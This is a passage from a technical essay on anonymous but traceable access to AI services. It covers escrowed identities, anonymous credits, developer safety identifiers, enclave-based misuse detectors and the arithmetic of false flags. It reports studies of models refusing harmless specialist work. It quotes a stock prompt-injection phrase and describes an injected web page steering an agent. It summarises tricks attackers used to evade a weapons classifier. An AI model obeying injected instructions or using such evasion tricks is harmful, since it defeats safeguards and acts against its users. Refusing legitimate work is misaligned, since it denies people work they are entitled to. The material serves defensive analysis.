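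6. If a quorum agrees to a reveal, the reviewers use their shares to compute *pkʳ* from *E₁*, and divide *E₂* by it. That leaves *P*, which the provider looks up in its register.

As in the Cerberus example, the reviewers' public key is 13 and all multiplication is modulo 23. Let the customer's secret be 3, so *P* = 2³ = 8. For one request the software picks *r* = 4 and sends (16, 6). For the next it picks *r* = 9 and sends (6, 1). The provider knows that 8 belongs to this customer, but in a group of realistic size it could not link either pair to 8 or to the other pair. If reviewers 1 and 3 vote to reveal the sender of the first request, their shares combine to give 18, as before. Dividing by 18 modulo 23 means multiplying by 9, and 6 × 9 = 54 leaves a remainder of 8, the customer's *P*.

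The proof in step 4 prevents a customer from encrypting junk. Along with the credential, the software publishes a commitment *C = gᵘ·hᵛ*, where *h* is another public element and *v* is random. The commitment fixes *u* without disclosing it. The software then picks random numbers *u′*, *v′* and *r′* and builds a dummy version of each quantity: *C′ = g^u′·h^v′*, *E₁′ = g^r′* and *E₂′ = g^u′·pk^r′*. It hashes the real and dummy quantities together, along with the hash of the prompt, to get a number *c*. Finally it sends *c* and three responses:

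*a = u′ − cu*, *b = v′ − cv*, *d = r′ − cr*.

The random numbers hide the secrets in the responses, but the provider can still rebuild the dummies. For the encrypted identity it computes

*g^a · pk^d · E₂^c = g^(u′ − cu) · pk^(r′ − cr) · g^(cu) · pk^(cr) = g^u′ · pk^r′ = E₂′*.

It rebuilds *C′* and *E₁′* in the same way, hashes everything, and accepts if the result is *c*. The response *a* appears in the checks of both *C* and *E₂*, so the credential and the encryption must contain the same secret. Changing one letter of the prompt changes the hash and makes the check fail, so the provider cannot move an encrypted identity from a harmless prompt to a harmful one. Each side does about eight exponentiations plus the work for the credential itself. This is little computation compared with running a large model.

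### Ways the provider could still recognise a customer

The customer's software should not get *pk* from the provider. Zaverucha advises against having the issuer vouch for the auditor's key, because the issuer and auditor are supposed to be separate. A provider that passed off its own key as the reviewers' key could decrypt every identity by itself.

Zaverucha also rules out elliptic curves with an efficient pairing, a function that can test whether group elements form an Elgamal encryption. This restriction matters more on an AI service than in the original setting, because the provider has a list of every customer's *P* and could use a pairing to test each one against a request until it found a match.

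The random number *r* is just as sensitive, since anyone who knows it can compute *pkʳ* and recover *P*. If the provider writes the chat app, it could make the app choose numbers that look random but that it can predict. Customers would need software from somebody else, or at least open code that outsiders can compare with the app installed on customers' phones. A web page is poorly suited to running this code because the provider can serve one person a different version.

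With U-Prove, the verifier sees an identifier for the credential, so it can tell that two requests using the same credential come from one customer. The software could avoid this by collecting many credentials and using each one once. Zaverucha recommends giving each credential its own secret, so that someone who steals the auditor's key can't use it to link a customer's activity. The provider then has to record many values of *P* for each customer.

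None of this hides the customer's internet address. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Identity Escrow Scheme with Appointed Verifiers*, assume that users connect through a mix network or onion routing, which pass messages through several relays to hide where they came from. The customer must also be logged out while sending prompts, so saved conversations would have to move from the provider's servers to the customer's device.

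Before voting, the reviewers should also confirm that the proof is valid and matches the prompt in front of them, and find out when the customer made it and for which provider. Zaverucha warns that if they decrypt whatever the provider sends, they become "a simple decryption oracle", and the provider alone decides whom to expose. The software can also bind the rules for reveals into the proof, so that each request carries the rules in force when the customer sent it. If a provider later loosened its rules and tried to apply them to old requests, the reviewers would notice, though they could still choose to ignore the original rules.

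### Where the idea came from

*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced the arrangement for logging in to a service. One of its examples is a parking garage with an automated gate. The owner needs to know that a driver has paid, but not who the driver is. If somebody is murdered in the garage, however, the owner and the police have good reason to find out who came in. Drivers could therefore give the gate an encrypted identity and a proof that a third party can decrypt it.

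Kilian and Petrank distinguish escrowed identity from key escrow, in which an authority keeps the means to decrypt people's private communications. Key escrow doesn't benefit the people communicating, so they have good reason to avoid it. Escrowed identity can give people more privacy, because they would otherwise usually have to identify themselves to get access, as most customers of AI services do today.

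Group signatures, an older tool, provide most of what is needed here. A group signature shows that some member of the group signed a message, without showing which one. Ateniese et al. (2000) credit Chaum and van Heyst with the idea in 1991. A group manager can open a signature to find the signer, but nobody, including the manager, can attribute a signature to the wrong member. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe the usual construction, which closely resembles the protocol above. A member picks a secret key, the manager certifies a value computed from it, and the member proves in zero knowledge that they hold both the key and the certificate. Because the certificate stays hidden, a customer could use the same one for any number of requests without making them linkable. That would remove the need for U-Prove's stack of single-use credentials.

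In an ordinary group signature, the manager both admits members and identifies signers. Kilian and Petrank split these jobs between an issuer and an escrow agency. In their version based on group signatures, the agency recovers a value like *P* and must ask the issuer whose it is, so neither can identify anyone alone. They point out that this is both a weakness and a protection. A provider could shield a valuable customer by refusing to look up *P*, or the register could be lost if the provider went out of business. Kilian and Petrank suggest that the issuer could keep the agency informed of which value belongs to whom. That would remove the provider's veto, but also a layer of customers' protection against the reviewers.

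The early proposals came with little proof of security. Kilian and Petrank told readers to put "Well, it sure looks to us that..." before each of the paper's security claims. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya later defined security formally and proved that their scheme meets the definition under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* describes a variant in which the group manager chooses in advance which members it will be able to trace, and can later prove that it could not trace the others. The paper compares this to a wiretap, which captures only what happens after it is installed, and then extends the scheme to allow access to the past. A provider could use the proof to show the public how few customers it could trace. But the provider would need to suspect someone in advance, and when it finds a harmful prompt, it usually has only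 the prompt and no suspect.

### Anonymous access without a reveal

Several projects omit the step that reveals a user's identity. The Open Anonymity Project, created by two doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, lets people use commercial models without telling anyone who they are. According to the project's *Open Anonymity Station*, the user first collects blind-signed tickets, then gives them to a server called a station, which checks them and returns a short-lived API key. The user's browser uses that key to send prompts directly, so the station doesn't see them.

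*oa-chat*, the Open Anonymity Project's description of its chat app, promises that every request is separate from every other. But the app uses one key per session, so the provider can link the prompts within a session but not one session to the next. The project does not claim to hide the prompts from the provider. The Brave Technologist's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)* gives the example of someone asking where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people might ask that, and the question becomes sensitive only when the provider knows who asked.

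If a user of this system asks for help with a fraud, the provider can cancel the temporary key or cut off the station, though cutting off the station would also block all its other users. Nobody can trace the user through the blind-signed tickets, even with a court order.

*A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies partially blind signatures to subscriptions and API credit. These signatures let the provider read one agreed part of a token, such as an expiry date, while the rest stays hidden. A subscriber can then send unlimited requests until that date. Mao and colleagues consider only dishonest customers who want more service than they paid for, so someone who pays for the service and uses it for fraud would count as an honest customer.

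*ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) instead has volunteers submit other people's prompts through their own browsers and accounts, for which they earn credit. Software on the volunteer's side screens out some unwanted prompts. Escrowed identity would work badly with this system, because revealing the account identity would name the volunteer rather than the person who wrote the prompt.

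Engineers are also trying to standardise anonymous payment. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a draft for the research group that advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on cryptography, describes tokens that hold a balance. A customer who buys 100 credits and spends 3 discloses the amount spent and a nullifier, a random number that marks the token as used. The customer also proves the balance was large enough and receives a new token worth 97 credits, which the provider can't connect with the old one. If the customer tries to spend the old token again, the provider recognises the nullifier and refuses.

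The draft has no reveal step, and the name on a purchase would not prove who used the credits, because customers can pass them on. To do this safely, Schlesinger and Katz recommend spending zero credits to get a fresh token. Each token carries a context value that the provider sees at purchase and at spending. A provider could recognise each customer by giving everyone a different value, so customers need to know that they share theirs with many others.

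These tokens could pay for requests that carry an escrowed identity. The customer would have to prove that the payment and the encrypted identity come from the same registered account. Otherwise the anonymous payment system would be separate from the tracing system, and customers could still trade credits among themselves.

### Prepaid credits that expose a cheat

In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a scheme that keeps customers anonymous unless they break a mathematical rule. A customer picks a secret key *k* and deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out funds according to fixed rules. The contract records a hash of *k* with the deposit. The customer uses one numbered ticket per request and proves in zero knowledge that the deposit covers the tickets.

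A provider can't know the cost of a request until the model has finished writing, so each ticket counts as the maximum price and the provider refunds the difference. With a deposit of *D*, refunds so far of *R* and a maximum price of *Cₘₐₓ*, the customer may use ticket *i* if

*(i + 1) · Cₘₐₓ ≤ D + R*,

counting tickets from zero. A $10 deposit pays for 100 tickets at 10 cents each. If the first 50 requests cost only 4 cents each, the refunds come to $3 and pay for another 30 tickets.

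To stop a customer from using a ticket twice, the software computes three numbers for ticket *i* and message *M*:

*a = H(k, i)*, *x = H(M)*, *y = k + a·x*.

It sends *x* and *y*, along with the hash of *a*, which acts as the nullifier. One request gives the provider a single point on a straight line whose slope it doesn't know, so the point gives away nothing about *k*. A different message with the same ticket has the same nullifier and gives a second point on the same line. The provider can then calculate

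*a = (y₁ − y₂) / (x₁ − x₂)* and *k = y₁ − a·x₁*.

This is Shamir's secret sharing with a threshold of two, except that the customer creates both shares. Suppose the key is 7 and the slope for this ticket is 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Two prompts that hash to 1 and 3 give *y* values of 10 and 5. From these two points, the slope is 5 / (−2), which is 3 modulo 11, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. Anyone who has the key can prove the cheating to the contract and claim the deposit.

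This penalty punishes double spending, but an honest customer could also trigger it by accident. If a customer's phone and laptop share one key and both use ticket 41, the customer loses the deposit. Theft creates a similar problem. The primer *Anonymous credentials* warns that someone who steals a single anonymous credential can clone it many times without detection. Crapis and Buterin's rule exposes a clone when the thief and the owner use the same ticket, but the owner loses the deposit.

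A request for help with building a weapon does not reuse a ticket, so the formula does not apply to it. Crapis and Buterin add a separate policy deposit for such cases. A provider that finds a prohibited prompt sends the prompt's nullifier to the contract, optionally with evidence or a reason, and the contract burns the deposit by sending it to an address from which nobody can spend it. The customer loses money without anyone learning their name. The provider gains nothing from a false accusation, and the public can count how often it makes one. It could still be careless, since a wrongly burned deposit costs it nothing directly.

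Crapis and Buterin do not explain how the contract finds the right deposit to burn. The nullifier doesn't identify the deposit, and if it did, the provider could link the request to a payment. One solution would be to make customers prove, before they withdraw a policy deposit or send another request, that none of their tickets is on the list of burned nullifiers.

In the public discussion of the proposal, a former engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found a mistake much like reusing a chat token. In one version, the provider keeps an encrypted running total of each customer's refunds and signs it after every request. The customer sent the same encrypted total back with the next request, so the provider could recognise it without being able to read it. In a simulation, the commenter reconstructed every customer's full chain of requests from the log. Crapis and Buterin changed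 the design so that the customer's software re-randomises the encrypted total before sending it.

### The identifiers that developers already send

Businesses that build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models already have a simple form of escrow. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but doesn't require, that developers hash each end user's username or email address and attach the result to every request from that user as a stable identifier. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also makes identifiers optional and asks developers to hash them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such identifiers to several providers, including Meta.

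The provider has the prompts and the identifiers, while the developer has the list that connects identifiers to people. In the homework example, the provider could tell the tutoring company that user 7f3a had asked how to make a nerve agent, but only the company could identify the pupil. This hides names from the provider, but the company usually sees the prompts too and can match them to names. Anthropic advises developers to store an identifier with each API call so that they can find a particular violation in their own systems.

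The identifier lets the provider act against a user without knowing the user's name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may first delay replies to a suspicious user while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models. As of June 2026, OpenAI could not unblock an identifier, so a user blocked by mistake would need a new one from the developer. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

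Hashing an email address protects privacy only weakly. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, and OpenAI has the addresses of its own ChatGPT customers. A developer can prevent this by using a random identifier or by computing the hash with a secret key. With either method, the provider could still link a user's requests, because the identifier stays the same each time.

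A developer can also identify a user without anyone's agreement, refuse to identify one, or name the wrong person. The provider has no proof that an identifier belongs to a real user, since the developer could have made it up. This arrangement costs almost nothing compared with a committee of reviewers and is already in use, but it depends on the honesty of a developer that may want to protect a valuable customer.

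### When the accuser could have written the prompt

Message franking protects chat senders from recipients who fabricate messages. On an AI service, the provider is the recipient, and it also runs the channel, keeps the log and makes the accusation, so its log alone doesn't prove that a user sent a prompt. The encrypted connection doesn't prove it either, because both ends hold the keys that authenticate the traffic, and the provider could forge a convincing record of a prompt that nobody sent.

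The proof in step 4 deals with this. Because the software mixes the prompt's hash into it, the proof also serves as the customer's signature on the prompt, and nobody can make one without the secret *u*. This protection fails if the provider knows *u*. Zaverucha allows a version in which *u* is something like a social security number, so that the issuer can identify the holder without keeping a register. An AI provider that used this version could issue itself a credential containing the customer's number and sign any prompt as that customer.

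A dishonest provider could also falsify the register to frame a customer, such as Maria Lopez. It could pick its own secret, record the matching *P* under her name, and send itself a prompt about making explosives. Every proof would be valid, and the reviewers would correctly recover *P* and find Maria's name beside it in the register. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya avoid this kind of problem by assuming that every user already has a public key and has proved that they know its secret. Maria could then sign her own register entry. Most consumers have no such key, so a provider would need a substitute, such as a public log of registrations where customers could spot entries they didn't make.

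Signatures also make prompts harder to deny. Maria can say that the provider invented an unsigned prompt about her violent husband, and nobody can prove otherwise. But a signature lets someone who steals the logs verify that a registered customer sent the prompt, though not which customer. If a reveal or a leak of the reviewers' key exposed her name, the thief could prove to a newspaper that the prompt came from her account.

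Tyagi and colleagues' asymmetric message franking produces evidence that convinces only the recipient and the moderator. This suggests a compromise in which the provider takes the recipient's place and the reviewers take the moderator's. The provider could not fool the reviewers with an invented prompt, and a stolen log would prove nothing to anyone else. The scheme would first need to be adapted, because it assumes that the recipient knows who sent the message. The reviewers would also be able to forge evidence, so forging would have to require a quorum so that no single reviewer could frame a customer.

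Another starting point is Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme, in which a member can prove membership only to a verifier appointed by the group manager. The manager gives the member one piece of a certificate and encrypts the other for the verifier. Outsiders can't tell a real pair of pieces from a fake, so a member can't convince them even if the member wants to. The scheme covers proof of membership but not the contents of a prompt, and a thief who stole both the verifier's key and the logs could check the proofs in them.

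A provider can reduce the harm more simply by deleting evidence on schedule. But if it kept a plain hash of the prompt, somebody could still confirm a guess at a short prompt after the provider had deleted the text. Facebook's franking prevents this by combining the message with a random number, and an AI service could do the same. Once the provider deletes the text and the number, the remaining proof no longer shows what the customer asked.

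Framing is the more serious of these two risks for an AI service. If reviewers can't rule out that a prompt was invented, they have no sound basis for revealing a name. Deniability matters mainly after a name is revealed, which the escrow should make rare. A designer who can't yet build the compromise should therefore choose the ordinary signature.

### Replies, web pages and hidden instructions

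A customer can't sign the model's reply in advance, so a dishonest provider could forge it. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model replies with a safety warning. The provider could show reviewers the signed question next to a forged reply that explains how to make a poisonous gas. To guard against this, the provider could sign a hash of the prompt and reply on delivery, and the customer's software could keep the signed hash as a receipt. The customer could then use the receipt to challenge a forged reply, but only after learning of the accusation, which may be after their identity has been revealed.

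Longer conversations partly solve the problem. Chat software commonly resends the earlier exchanges with each new prompt, so the customer's next signature can cover the replies as they arrived, but no customer signature covers the last reply. A customer could also alter the model's earlier replies before resending them to make it look as though the model had already agreed to help. The provider's receipts would expose this, so the receipts are useful to both sides. Reviewers should still be careful about judging a customer by what a model wrote, since the customer may have asked for something much milder.

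Prompts also contain text that the customer didn't write, such as web pages, emails and attached documents. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, such as OpenAI's example "ignore the previous instructions and do this instead". Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the agent request code for breaking into a server. The customer's software signs that request like any other. The signature proves that the customer's software sent the text, but not that the customer wrote, read or wanted it.

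The software could hash each part of a request separately and label it as typed text, a file, or a page from a particular address. Reviewers could then see that the harmful instruction came from a web page. But a criminal who controls the software could label their own words as a web page. Reviewers would have to check the label against an independent copy of the page, and the page may have changed or disappeared since the request.

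The party that adds text should sign it. If the provider's search tool fetches a page, the provider should sign that page. A developer such as the tutoring company usually adds instructions that its users never see, such as to answer only homework questions. A pupil's software can't sign those instructions, so the company should. Reviewers would need to read them before deciding whether the pupil or the company asked for something harmful.

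## Finding misuse when no recipient reports it

Signatures and escrowed identities can't help trace misuse until someone brings a request to the reviewers. In chat between people, the recipient of an abusive message usually reports it. A customer who asked a model for a phishing email won't report the request, and the people who later lose money to the email never see the exchange that produced it.

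Customers sometimes have reason to report a request from their own account, for example after a key theft or a prompt injection, but the escrowed identity is then only the victim's. When the customer is the abuser, the report has to come from the provider's detector, a detector inside an enclave, the developer whose app carried the request, or an outsider who has the output.

### Why people hesitate to report in chat

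Chat platforms can't count on recipients to report misuse either. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 Anti-Defamation League survey in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment had not reported it. To learn more about why, Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of encrypted messaging apps. Participants arranged cards on a digital board to show who they thought would see a report, then said what they would do in hypothetical cases of harassment. Most had received only spam, so their answers are largely predictions about their own behaviour.

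Participants' main worry was that a report exposes the reporter's own messages. WhatsApp sends moderators the last five messages of a reported conversation, and Facebook Messenger sends 30. One participant said she would report an abusive photo of herself in a group chat, where other people could see it, but would delete it in a private chat so that no moderator could identify her from it. Others doubted that a report would help, since banning an abuser who has already written down a victim's address doesn't make the victim safer. Participants also worried that moderators would act too slowly, leak what they read or side with the abuser. They trusted a platform's paid moderators more than volunteers from their own community.

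None of this explains why a customer who wanted harmful help stays silent, but much of it applies to outside victims. To report a romance scam, someone who lost their savings would have to hand over months of intimate messages, and they would probably not get the money back. A developer has a similar commercial worry, because a report exposes its users' conversations and may drive away a customer.

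An automated detector can flag misuse that people are reluctant to report, but it can also raise ten thousand flags before anyone has judged whether even one is worth pursuing. A chat report reaches moderators only after a person has read the message and decided it is worth reporting.

Chat apps can also flag suspicious messages to the user and let them decide what to do. WhatsApp's Scam Alert does this by checking messages on the user's phone. According to Meta, no message content leaves the phone for this purpose, and the company receives only anonymous totals. An AI provider could warn its customer too, but this wouldn't help when the customer is the one planning the fraud, since they already know about it.

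The interviews give some support to escrow, because participants said they would share more if moderators couldn't tell who they were. One said she would then be comfortable sharing her entire chat. Customers would have similar protection if reviewers read flagged prompts without names, although the customers would not have chosen to share them.

### The provider's detector

The provider's own software can examine every request, and providers already report some customers based on what it finds. OpenAI looks for child sexual abuse material using its own models, fingerprints of known images, and a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. It reports uploads of this material and requests for it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the accounts.

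OpenAI sent 75,027 of these reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of offenders is probably smaller, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image. A report may also include information about the user, but under escrow the provider could supply a name only after obtaining a reveal.

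*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector Anthropic built for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes its reply, a small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity and computes a score. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger detector, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. The system then combines both detectors' scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

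The larger detector checks the prompt and the reply together because attackers had learned to make each look harmless alone. Some scattered parts of a forbidden question through computer code and told the model to reassemble them. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

Reviewers would need both halves of the exchange for the same reason. The customer's signature doesn't cover the reply, so the provider would have to prove separately that the reply is genuine. The detector's score can't prove this, because it shows only that a program found the exchange suspicious.

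The provider could also mislead reviewers by leaving out context. Suppose a nurse explains her job and then asks which dose of a painkiller is fatal. Without the explanation, the question looks much worse. For chat, *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* has the platform count the messages each side sends and receives, so that moderators can see how many a reporter has omitted. An AI provider is both the platform and the reporter, so its own counts would not prevent it from omitting messages. Reviewers should instead require the whole conversation up to the flagged prompt and check it against the customer's signatures.

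### A detector inside an enclave

Meta has published the most about how it handles abuse in conversations it can't read. Its Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, lets people talk to its AI model in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that "no one — not even Meta" can read the conversation. In August the company still described the feature as rolling out, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*.

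Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the underlying system. The user's phone first obtains an anonymous credential showing that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp. It connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Before sending any text, the phone checks a statement from the server's hardware about which software the enclave is running, and compares it with a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave keeps no messages after the session.

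Screening for misuse happens inside the enclave, where the model can refuse a request and separate classifiers can also trigger a refusal (Christakis and Swire, 2026, *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*). The refusal leaves the enclave encrypted, like any other reply. Meta also hides the size of the traffic to and from the classifiers so that its staff cannot infer a verdict from it. A human can review a message only if the user chooses to report it.

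WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, told reporters that the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop responding, according to Good Morning America. But closing the app or locking the phone erases the session's context, so a persistent user can presumably start over. The design can block some misuse, but it gives reviewers nothing they can use to trace it.

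Other companies have made similar commitments. Christakis and Swire describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute as essentially the same pattern, with AI models running in verified enclaves that the operator cannot read. Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer that encrypts conversations with a key kept on the user's device. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, quotes him as saying that only the user has access to a conversation. Marlinspike also plans to bring Confer's technology to Meta AI. An operator that cannot read conversations cannot investigate a harmful one unless somebody gives it a copy.

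An escrow scheme would need an enclave that lets flagged requests out. The customer's software would send it the prompt, the escrowed identity and the signature, all encrypted. The enclave would run the model and the detector. If the detector raised no flag, the enclave would return the reply and erase everything. If it did, the enclave would also encrypt the exchange so that only the reviewers could read it. The enclave would then sign the encrypted exchange and pass it on.

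The enclave's signature would show that a known version of the detector had flagged the request and that the model had written the reply. A provider that runs its own detector can hand reviewers an unflagged prompt from a critic, or forge a reply. With the enclave, it would have to break the hardware or change the published software to do either.

The provider could still tell which connection produced a flagged exchange if the exchange left the enclave at the same moment as the reply. To hide the timing, the enclave could hold flagged exchanges and release them in fixed-size batches, filling any gaps with dummy entries.

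Showing customers what the detector looks for is harder. Meta publishes fingerprints of the software and models it loads, so outsiders can notice a change, but a fingerprint does not show which prompts a detector will flag. As Scheffler and Mayer explain, operators keep detectors secret so that offenders can't learn to evade them, but then users can't easily verify that the detector finds only what the operator claims. Independent auditors could test each new version on harmless prompts and publish the results before the enclave starts using it.

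Enclaves also have bugs. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm found several flaws before launch that undermined the privacy of Meta's system, and Meta has since patched them all. Christakis and Swire count 28 issues, eight of them severe. One could have let the software that manages the server read the enclave's protected memory. An attacker who broke into an escrow scheme's enclave could read prompts but would still need a quorum to decrypt the identities.

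Providers may not want an enclave that reports misuse. Christakis and Swire note that lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew or should have known, so careful monitoring creates evidence that plaintiffs can use. They discuss the wrongful-death suits filed against OpenAI in April 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge case, in which the company controversially failed to refer a user to the authorities. A company that can't read conversations is less exposed to such claims, although plaintiffs can still argue that it should have designed better safeguards. An enclave that sends flags to outside reviewers would create the records that Meta's design avoids.

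### Developers and outsiders

A developer often understands a request better than the provider does. A company that runs a security course knows why its students ask about break-ins, and can tell when one of them stops following the exercises. If a developer's app shows one person's AI-generated images to others, those people can also report them, much as chat recipients would. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to give users a visible way to flag harmful content, to send those complaints to a monitored queue, and to connect every upload with a user.

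If the user's own software signed the request, the developer can pass that signature on to reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers have only the developer's word. The developer has a reason to accuse someone, because a provider that finds misuse under the developer's key may cut off the whole app, and blaming one user could prevent that.

An outside victim can show the phishing email or fake photograph they received, and an investigator may have thousands of copies. But the escrowed identity went to the provider with the request and is not in the output, so an outsider usually cannot prove which company's model produced the material, let alone which account requested it.

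The provider could search its stored replies for a passage that a victim supplies. That works only if the passage came from its own model, the offender didn't rewrite it, and the provider hasn't yet deleted the reply. Many services delete ordinary API replies within 30 days, but a fraud can take longer to discover. If the model ran in an enclave that erased unflagged requests, the provider would have nothing to search.

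A watermark could help an outsider identify the provider whose model produced a text. In a common method, the model slightly favours words selected by a secret key, and a detector with the same key checks whether a text contains more of them than chance would explain. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) reports tests on 5,000 texts without a watermark. One detector, set to a false alarm rate of 1%, wrongly flagged 0.94% of them, and the same detector set to 0.1% flagged 0.08%. The watermark was much less reliable when the text was changed. A configuration chosen for its robustness to such changes passed only 5 of 50 robustness tests.

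Even a perfect watermark of this kind would identify only the model. A provider could give each account its own mark, but then it could recognise everything a customer published with the model's help, which would defeat the purpose of hiding who sent each request. The customer's intent would also be unclear from the output, since a company that trains employees to spot phishing might ask for the same email as a criminal. Still, an outsider's complaint starts from harm that has already occurred, whereas a detector can only estimate the likelihood of harm from the text of a request.

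### How often detectors are wrong

In December 2025, Anthropic tested its weapons detector on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The detector flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for a system the company had described the year before. The false-flag rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.05%, and is presumably lower because some flags were right. The probe alone sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger detector.

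*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the errors of detectors that flag help with cyberattacks. Misuse is difficult to detect in this area because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. The results below are for the probe the Google researchers selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model they instructed to act as a detector.

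| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain requests for help with an attack, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
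| Attacks disguised as part of a story, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A provider can move the threshold to get fewer false flags but more missed attacks, or the reverse. Kramár and colleagues gave a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They gave a false flag on a harmless security question only one twenty-fifth of the weight of one on ordinary traffic, and considered an occasional error there acceptable. That tolerance is reasonable when a flag leads to a refusal or a second check, but it is harder to defend when a flag sends someone's prompt to reviewers who can vote to identify them.

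Biologists may face a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether AI models would help screen genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6%. These were refusals by the models, not flags from a misuse detector, but they show how much legitimate specialist work can resemble dangerous work.

### Ten million requests a day

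Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of requests correctly.

In general, with *A* abusive and *N* innocent requests, a detection rate *t* and a false-flag rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

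*A·t / (A·t + N·f)*.

*N* is so much larger than *A* that even a tiny *f* fills the queue with innocent requests. In the table, only the false-flag rate changes.

| False-flag rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 90 | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

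Cutting the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the queue much shorter, but eleven out of twelve flags are still wrong. For half the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about one innocent request in 111,000.

The result depends just as much on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were abusive, about 47% of the requests flagged by a detector with a 0.1% false-flag rate would be abusive. A provider can't easily find out how common abuse is, because its figures don't include the abuse its detector misses. It can estimate the missed abuse by having people check a random sample of unflagged requests, but that means reading prompts it had promised to leave alone.

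A second detector can remove many of the false flags. If it kept 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, the original 10,090 flags would shrink to 81 true and 100 false. This assumes that the second detector doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both mistake a chemistry teacher's question for a request for a weapon recipe, the teacher is still flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

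An average rate also doesn't show who receives the false flags. Suppose 100,000 of the day's requests are harmless security questions, and the detector wrongly flags 6.7% of them but only 0.01% of other innocent requests. The security questions would produce 6,700 false flags and the others about 990. A security researcher who asked 20 such questions a day would receive more than one false flag a day on average. If requests are unlinkable, reviewers can't see that they cleared the same person yesterday, so they would have to judge each request afresh.

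Errors would affect ordinary customers over time too. Someone who sends ten innocent requests a day makes 3,650 a year. If errors fall at random, a false-flag rate of 0.1% gives that person a 97% chance of at least one false flag in a year. At 0.01%, the chance is 31%. A flag is therefore weak grounds for revealing an identity, and the decision has to rest mainly on the reviewers' judgement. Misuse that is visible only across many requests would need a different kind of detector.

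### What "unreported prompts stay private" can mean

An AI provider that runs an ordinary detector can promise only that the customer's name stays encrypted. If it used an enclave that releases only flagged requests, it could also promise that no person reads an unflagged prompt unless the enclave's hardware is compromised.

Scheffler and Mayer say a moderation system has full client privacy if neither detection nor the response to it gives the provider or anyone else new information. Meta's enclave comes close to this when it refuses a request without reporting it to anyone. No escrow scheme can meet the definition, because a reveal requires someone besides the customer to learn about the request. In 2023, Scheffler and Mayer were especially concerned about systems that disclose content from encrypted services, and did not consider those systems trustworthy enough to deploy.

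An accurate promise would therefore include the detector's false-positive rate. A provider could tell customers that nobody reads their prompts unless the detector flags them, that it wrongly flags about one innocent request in 10,000, and that nobody learns who sent a flagged request unless a quorum agrees. If the promise left out the rate, the provider could lower the detector's threshold and send ten times as many prompts to the reviewers without breaking its word. The provider could commit to a limit by programming the enclave to release at most a published number of requests a day, but an attacker could then use up the allowance with obvious abuse to hide something worse.

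Maria Lopez's question about leaving a violent husband could easily trigger a detector for violent threats. The reviewers would see at once that she was asking for help, and her name would stay encrypted, but several strangers would have read her question.

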